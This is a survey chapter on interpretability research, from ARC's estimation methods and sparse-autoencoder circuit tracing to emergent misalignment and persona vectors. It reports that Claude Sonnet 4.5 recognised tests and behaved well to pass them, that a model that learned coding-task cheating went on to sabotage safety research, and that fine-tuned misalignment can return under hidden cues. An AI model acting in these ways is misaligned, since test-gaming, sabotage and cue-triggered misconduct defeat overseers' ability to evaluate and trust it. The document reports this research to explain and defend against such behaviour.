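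Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method tracks the average activations and the correlations between neurons from layer to layer, and adds corrections for departures from a bell curve. In networks with 256 units per layer, four hidden layers and about 328,000 weights, the best versions had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

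The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which are ARC's main reason for doing this work. A failure that happens once in a million cases will probably not turn up in 6,000 tests. Using about as much computation as those tests, the method estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with a typical error below 30%.

However, these networks were untrained, and the method has good guarantees only for random weights. Training gives the weights structure, which ARC hopes to record as it forms and use in the estimate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares untrained networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder.

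The trained networks studied this way are tiny. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, most of which nobody understood to ARC's satisfaction. One group finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a model in this group with 10 parameters, a short calculation from the weights predicts an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a model with 32 parameters. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters. ARC could explain what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, but could not use this to estimate the model's accuracy well.

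Nanda and colleagues' network has 500 times as many parameters, but its task has a neat mathematical solution, and ARC's standard is much stricter. ARC measures, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Noting that a weight is positive adds one bit, for example, because it could equally have been negative. ARC calls a model fully understood only if the total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select the model. The explanation of the 10-parameter model takes about 40 bits, and ARC considers it plausible that this matches the number training needed. A long list of true facts about individual neurons would fail this test.

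None of these methods comes close to working on LLMs. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and predict from that how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, although anyone can measure the rate. He hopes gradient descent could find explanations automatically, much as training finds the networks. This would work only if explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

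## Features and circuits in production models

ARC's strict standard has so far limited its work to very small networks. Other researchers start from commercial LLMs and settle for partial explanations, which they check by altering the model and seeing whether its output changes as expected. Their methods developed from a toy theory about why single neurons are hard to interpret.

Many neurons in an LLM respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this happens because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is known as *superposition*. If each feature has its own direction, a layer with 1,000 neurons can represent only 1,000 features with directions at right angles to one another, but far more if the directions overlap slightly. Each neuron then helps represent many features.

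### Why rare features can share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze the strengths of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then recover them:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the feature strengths, $h$ is the compressed version and $x'$ is the reconstruction. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a learned offset called the bias. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

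With five features and two dimensions, $h$ is a point in a plane. The network reads feature $i$ by measuring how far $h$ reaches along $W_i$, so features whose directions overlap interfere with one another. Suppose that all five are equally important, that only one is present at a time, at full strength, and that the bias is zero. The total loss over the five possible inputs is

$$\sum_i \left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

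The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. With directions of length 1, three possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Loss without ReLU | Loss with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three left out | 3 | 3 |
| Two pairs pointing in opposite directions, one left out | 5 | 1 |
| All five in a pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

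Without ReLU, the network performs best when it keeps two features and drops the rest. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so features that point away from each other no longer interfere.

In the pentagon, each feature is 72° from two others and 144° from the other two. If only feature 1 is present, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative ones. A negative bias can remove the two readings of 0.31 as well, but it also lowers feature 1's reading. Making the directions 20% longer restores that reading to 1.

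The readings become unreliable when two features are present together. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength and the bias is zero, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, gives 0.62. Sharing dimensions is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. When each feature is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. This falls to 26% when each is present a fifth of the time, and to 8% when each is present a tenth of the time.

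The trained networks behaved accordingly. When features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets with

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is $1/(1 + 2\times0.31^2 + 2\times0.81^2) = 2/5$. The changes between arrangements are abrupt. If one feature becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network drops the rare feature.

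Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition could therefore be very common in LLMs, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tries to derive scaling laws from it. But Elhage and colleagues think the neat geometry may be partly peculiar to their toy model, and say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. To predict how features are arranged, their theory requires a list of the features with their importance and frequency, which nobody has for an LLM.

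### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, it may be possible to work out the list from many activations. Researchers try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations $h$ of the first:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e),\qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

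This reverses the toy model. The vector $f$ has many more entries than $h$ and holds the strengths of the supposed features, while the unit-length columns of $W_d$ are their directions. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing $h$, the second penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

The pentagon shows why the second term is necessary. An activation produced by feature 1 alone can be rebuilt from feature 1 at strength 1 or from its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the correct one and $3.24\lambda$ for the other.

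The result is a dictionary of features, which researchers label by reading passages of text on which each feature is active. In the toy model, they could check the dictionary against the features they had put in. An LLM's features aren't known in advance, so researchers have to judge whether a feature is real by how understandable it is and what happens when someone changes it.

A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one point in a network but does not show how the network computed them. To study how features are computed, researchers use a *transcoder*, which has a similar design but learns to predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features.

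### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that used transcoders to trace how a model arrives at an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons (MLP layers), which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the neurons. Each feature in their *cross-layer* transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They trained it to minimise

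$$L = \sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{i}\rVert\,a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

where $y^\ell$ is the true output of MLP layer $\ell$, $\hat y^\ell$ is the imitation, $a^\ell_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $W^\ell_i$ holds its output weights, and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strong they are. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

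To explain the model's next token on one prompt, the researchers then go through these steps:

1. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The imitation now gives exactly the same output as the real model.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is simply $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the strength of $s$ times a weight, and the input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions.
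4. They remove features that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. They suppress or strengthen groups of features in the real model to see whether the effects match the graph.

Most of the evidence comes from the last step. The exact match in step 2 is not evidence about the mechanism, because the error nodes guarantee a match however bad the transcoder is.

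### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that it partly works out the answer, by first identifying that Dallas is in Texas, and partly relies on a memorised answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shorter path leads directly from Dallas to "Austin".

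When researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, while the features that prompt the model to name a capital barely changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because changing the state should make little difference if the model relies only on the direct path from Dallas. Substituting places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, so those features may fit the circuit less naturally.

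Haiku's arithmetic can be compared with that of the small networks that learned modular addition. To work out 36 + 59, Haiku uses several pathways in parallel. Some estimate the size of the sum, and another gets the last digit from a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 expected if it had added 6 and 6.

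This method is messier than the Clock algorithm, but the two may be related. In concurrent work, Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that LLMs use a Clock-like method, with separate calculations for different moduli. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show much the same method at different levels of precision.

### How the model recognises an unfamiliar name

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find out how a model can tell that it doesn't know something, so they asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up name, plays. The model guessed pickleball when prompted to continue plain text, but when asked as an assistant in a conversation, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

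The graph suggests that the assistant declines to answer by default. "Can't answer" features become active whenever a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers.

To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened the same features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

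The circuit also offers an explanation for why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, presumably in response to his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The singleton rate doesn't explain errors like this one.

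Some tests failed. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate, and they chose their published examples from the successes. They say that even in those examples they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

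Part of the gap comes from the transcoder's errors. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% on Haiku and 11.5% on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without error nodes to correct it, the smaller model's transcoder produced the same next token as the real model on only half of a set of prompts. The set excluded prompts that the real model got wrong or that were very easy for it. In one example graph, paths that ran entirely through features accounted for 61% of the influence on the answer, and the rest passed through error nodes, which nobody can interpret. On a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

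Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked the text after "(B)" as the correct answer, but the graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Older methods can explain some simple cases of attention that these graphs miss, such as the "induction heads" that let a model continue a repeated phrase.

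The graphs also show only active features, but in the case of unfamiliar names, the key step is that one group of features turns another off. The researchers found this by comparing questions about Batkin and Jordan, so they needed some idea of what to look for.

Changing features has similar effects one layer later in the graph's simplified model and the real model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the effects have the same direction). The discrepancies grow quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for broad claims, such as that Texas is an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin in the model's computation, than for the exact strength of each connection.

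### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

More than one circuit might reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, and then it would be unclear which one explains the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a combination of simpler logic gates in about 536 ways. Searching the network for two candidate algorithms didn't single out one explanation either, because both fitted perfectly, in 159 places overall.

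The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations down to one either.

XOR has only four cases, so many circuits can pass the test by luck. An LLM's circuit has to work on more varied inputs, which might rule out most of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might not have this problem, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why it would disappear. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

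Tests on language models have since given a mixed answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines groups of neurons like those Cammarata's essay gave as examples of interpretable neurons. The study tested every subset of each group on ordinary questions, using pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. This is somewhat reassuring for facts like the capital of Texas, but safety researchers are often interested in borderline cases, such as a request that a model only just refuses.

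Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes in the inputs or settings can produce vastly different circuits. They recommend reporting how stable a circuit is, as statisticians report a margin of error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees the circuit will stay the same under small changes to the examples used to find it. An attribution graph avoids some of this instability by explaining a single prompt, but it can't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on a paraphrase of that prompt.

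One reply is that circuits that look different may do the same thing, much as two programs can implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues this for circuits that vary with the inputs while the task stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) calls this the strongest objection to its own study, which varies seven reasonable analyst choices and checks whether the claims in a regulatory statement change. It compared what its circuits do and found that they were not interchangeable. So the reply probably holds for only some sets of circuits, and researchers need to test it each time.

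A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If changing the Texas features reliably changes the answer, it may not matter that other descriptions of the circuit exist. This is reasonable for controlling a behaviour that has already been tested, but less convincing for predicting what the model will do in a new situation, where two circuits that matched on every test could give different results.

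### Features depend on the dictionary

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and the choice affects what they find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none because the transcoder had split "say *during*" into narrower features for different contexts. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

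Splitting can also make general features miss some cases. If New York and Los Angeles get their own features, a feature for US cities may stop responding to those two. A smaller dictionary has broader features but captures less of what the model does. Grouping features by hand avoids the problem for one prompt, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the researcher's judgement. Some researchers are developing "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which contain both broad and narrow features.

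The number of steps in a graph also depends partly on the type of dictionary. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, the average path through one example graph was 3.7 steps long, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders had a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen kept activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged this chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. Because the number of steps varies with the tool, the swap from Texas to California is better evidence of two-step reasoning than the graph's shape.

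These difficulties bear on Simon and colleagues' hope that features will be the basic objects of the science. Chemists could disagree about an element's properties, but the number of elements did not depend on their instruments. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and preferred to define it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted this was slightly circular. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in the largest models are already understandable, researchers may come to rely less on dictionaries. However, in Ameisen and colleagues' tests on their models, transcoder features scored substantially better for interpretability than individual neurons did.

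### When a simpler tool does as well

The most influential criticism of sparse autoencoders came from researchers who had worked on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but didn't know what a better score would let anyone do.

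Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team expected a classifier built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better than one built directly on activations, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from models.

Sparse autoencoders seem most useful for discovery. They have revealed features that nobody had specifically looked for, including some that represent whether a model knows about a person. Google DeepMind thinks that researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better to collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

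When Anthropic reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team countered this with a *steering vector*, a direction in activation space that researchers add or subtract while the model runs. When the team subtracted a vector that represented awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

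The best vector came from the difference between just two contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team had no detailed account of how the model recognised tests. The safety review still made real use of interpretability, though it relied much more on features as directions than on circuits. Google DeepMind cautions that it is hard to verify whether such an intervention removes the model's awareness of being tested or changes behaviour through some side effect.

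Using attribution graphs in a safety review would be harder. Lindsey and colleagues think their method might, with luck, catch a hidden goal or deceptive reasoning, but could easily miss either. They say that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Since late 2025, the field has had two fairly distinct camps, known as ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Researchers in the ambitious camp aim to understand fully how networks work. Those in the pragmatic camp aim to solve particular safety problems with whatever understanding is available, and they judge methods by their results on measurable tasks.

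Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, also leads the Google DeepMind team that made the pragmatic case. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) pointed to the success of simple steering on Claude Sonnet. The team argues that complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Dictionary errors show no sign of going away. When someone disables a component, other parts of the model compensate, so experiments that disable parts one at a time can mislead. Models also now use tools and reason at length, and a graph for one token covers very little of that. The team thinks an additional researcher would usually do more good on practical problems, though it doesn't want ambitious work to stop. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic approach had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

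*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the pursuit of full understanding. It compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people judge whether it will keep working on future models, while a fix found by trial and error might stop working without warning.

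The essay's main evidence is that explanations of model behaviour have become simpler. In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. OpenAI's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trains new models with sparse circuits to do this, and hasn't yet shown that the approach works on existing models. The essay also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation anyone has devised.

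A sceptical reader replied that full understanding is impossible because an AI system contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty, the reader argued, would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do. Another reader defended the ambitious approach, arguing that developers who use a simple signal, such as a steering vector for deception, to choose between models will tend to select models whose deception the signal misses. A deeper understanding might let them find and correct the cause of the problem.

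Critics of the pragmatic camp also doubt that researchers can tell in advance which work will be important. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The reply is that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if nobody ever understands intelligence from first principles.

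Both camps still share many tools. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the insides of models, reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 1 to 4 billion parameters. This lets outsiders check whether the method works beyond Anthropic's models. The ambitious essay's next target is also a small model, a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The essay predicts that studying one would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

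## Character and group behaviour: theories at the level of conduct

Jack Lindsey's team changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour without a detailed account of the circuits involved. Some researchers leave circuits out of their explanations and use terms such as malice, character and social influence instead. The most studied case in this work began by accident. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology; by that analogy, this work is closer to psychology.

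### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and answers to them. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. The team, whose work later appeared in *Nature*, called this *emergent misalignment*.

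How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a preregistered set of 48. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

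*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control datasets that did not have this effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a security course. The second control is more informative because the model learns to write nearly the same insecure code, so the code alone can't be the cause.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of safety training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that it mainly makes models answer harmless questions in harmful ways, while their responses to harmful requests change little. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it without code, by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning.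 Because reinforcement learning scores carry far less information than written examples, they suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

### What kind of character would do this?

In the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many kinds of people, because it has to do so to predict stories, speeches and forum arguments well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training selects and refines one of these simulated characters, or *personas*, which they call the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is unlikely to be an ethical helper, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious on other subjects too.

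Bayes's rule gives a rough version of the argument:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{helpful}\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(y\mid x,\text{malicious})}{P(y\mid x,\text{helpful})}$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y$ is the answer. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious programmer plants a flaw in 50% of answers while a helpful one makes the same mistake in 0.5%. One flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 100, which makes them about even. The same reasoning explains the educational control, where the user asks for flawed code to use in a course. Both characters would write it, so the odds stay at 1 to 99.

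The persona account predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Taken literally, Bayes's rule predicts more misalignment than was observed. A second flawed answer would raise the odds to about 100 to 1, and Betley's model was trained on 6,000 flawed answers, yet only a fifth of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned. Other characters, such as a careless programmer or a joker, might also write bad code, and gradient descent need not follow the rule.

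The account connects results that would otherwise seem unrelated. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Another model was trained on many sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although the training data contained no examples of this. However, these results came before the account was stated in 2026, and explaining them is easier than predicting new ones.

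Some cases fit the persona account less naturally. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became broadly misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Perhaps unpopular tastes suggest a hostile character, but the persona account could have explained a harmless result just as easily. To make a prediction, researchers would have to measure, before training, which character the model associates with the data.

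### Instructions that keep a trait from spreading

If the stated reason for bad code matters, developers could supply one deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this by training GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

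They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The misalignment became much rarer in all three cases, including the one with unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow habit. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention them had no effect. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports a related case in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented these other behaviours.

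Tan and colleagues' explanation needs fewer assumptions about character. They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To test this, they taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to use capitals.

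In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before any training. In a simple setting with traits such as playfulness and brevity, this measurement predicted how much the instruction would suppress the trait after training. The persona account needs similar advance measurements for malice.

### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

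A model that behaves well after one of these remedies may still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. That share rose to 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a Python template, which resembled the training data.

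The cue doesn't have to involve code. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When it replied to someone bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for someone bored on a road trip.

This casts doubt on some apparent fixes. Wang and colleagues had made a misaligned model behave almost normally by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, but the misalignment still came back in response to code-related cues. It also came back in models trained on the educational dataset, so Betley's control had hidden some of the misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that after inoculation, even an instruction with the opposite meaning, "You write secure code", could trigger misaligned answers.

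Rao and colleagues found a different problem with quick realignment. In their first experiments, about 40 examples of safe financial advice realigned a model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the realigned model again.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" as well as general ones. The amendment is reasonable, but it makes the persona account harder to test. If the Assistant can have a different character in each context, researchers have to specify which features of a prompt bring out which character.

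### Looking for the persona in the activations

Finding the persona inside the network would make the account more testable. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Of 2.1 million features, the one that controlled misalignment most strongly was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature's direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

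The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of behaviour found no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Other features matched finer differences in conduct. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more active sarcasm features, and gave more satirical answers, than models trained on subtly bad advice.

Runjin Chen and colleagues found similar directions, called persona vectors, by comparing activations under contrasting instructions, such as to be evil or kind. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that how far a model shifts along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much of the trait it then shows. Chen's team proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious data before training. Tan and colleagues could have used this method to check in advance whether the model associates recorder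 solos with malice.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

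This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the intervention may have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread to other behaviour. The model had already been through assistant training, so the experiment can't show that the persona came from pretraining. The educational control also failed in this model, with 1.8 to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

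In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination, which fits the persona account. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the models learned the features from such stories.

### Explanations without a villain

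Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the model has not acquired a general evil persona. They recorded the model's activations on hundreds of test prompts before fine-tuning and measured how far each was from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it, distance had no consistent effect.

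The correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Distance also failed to predict what happened when they paraphrased a prompt or added random tokens to it, although a direction fitted to earlier scores predicted this moderately well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

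More damagingly, Li and colleagues found that the persona directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, but the direction from a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. Nadaf found that code shared its structure with other subjects, but studied a different model before fine-tuning and took the directions from descriptions of a speaker. Both results could be right if models share a representation of recklessness but fine-tuning on different datasets uses it in different ways.

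*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes testing this by training the model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve how different personas answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still became harmful, the collapse of these distinctions could not fully explain the harmful behaviour.

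Another explanation is that broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation, because training finds a general change more easily than a narrow one. Nadaf tested this against the persona account by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. If training examples are evidence about character, consistent misconduct in several subjects should be stronger evidence of bad character than the same amount in one. The mixture produced more misalignment than Nadaf could explain by adding up the separate weight changes or by the greater variety of the data. This favours the persona account, though only in one model.

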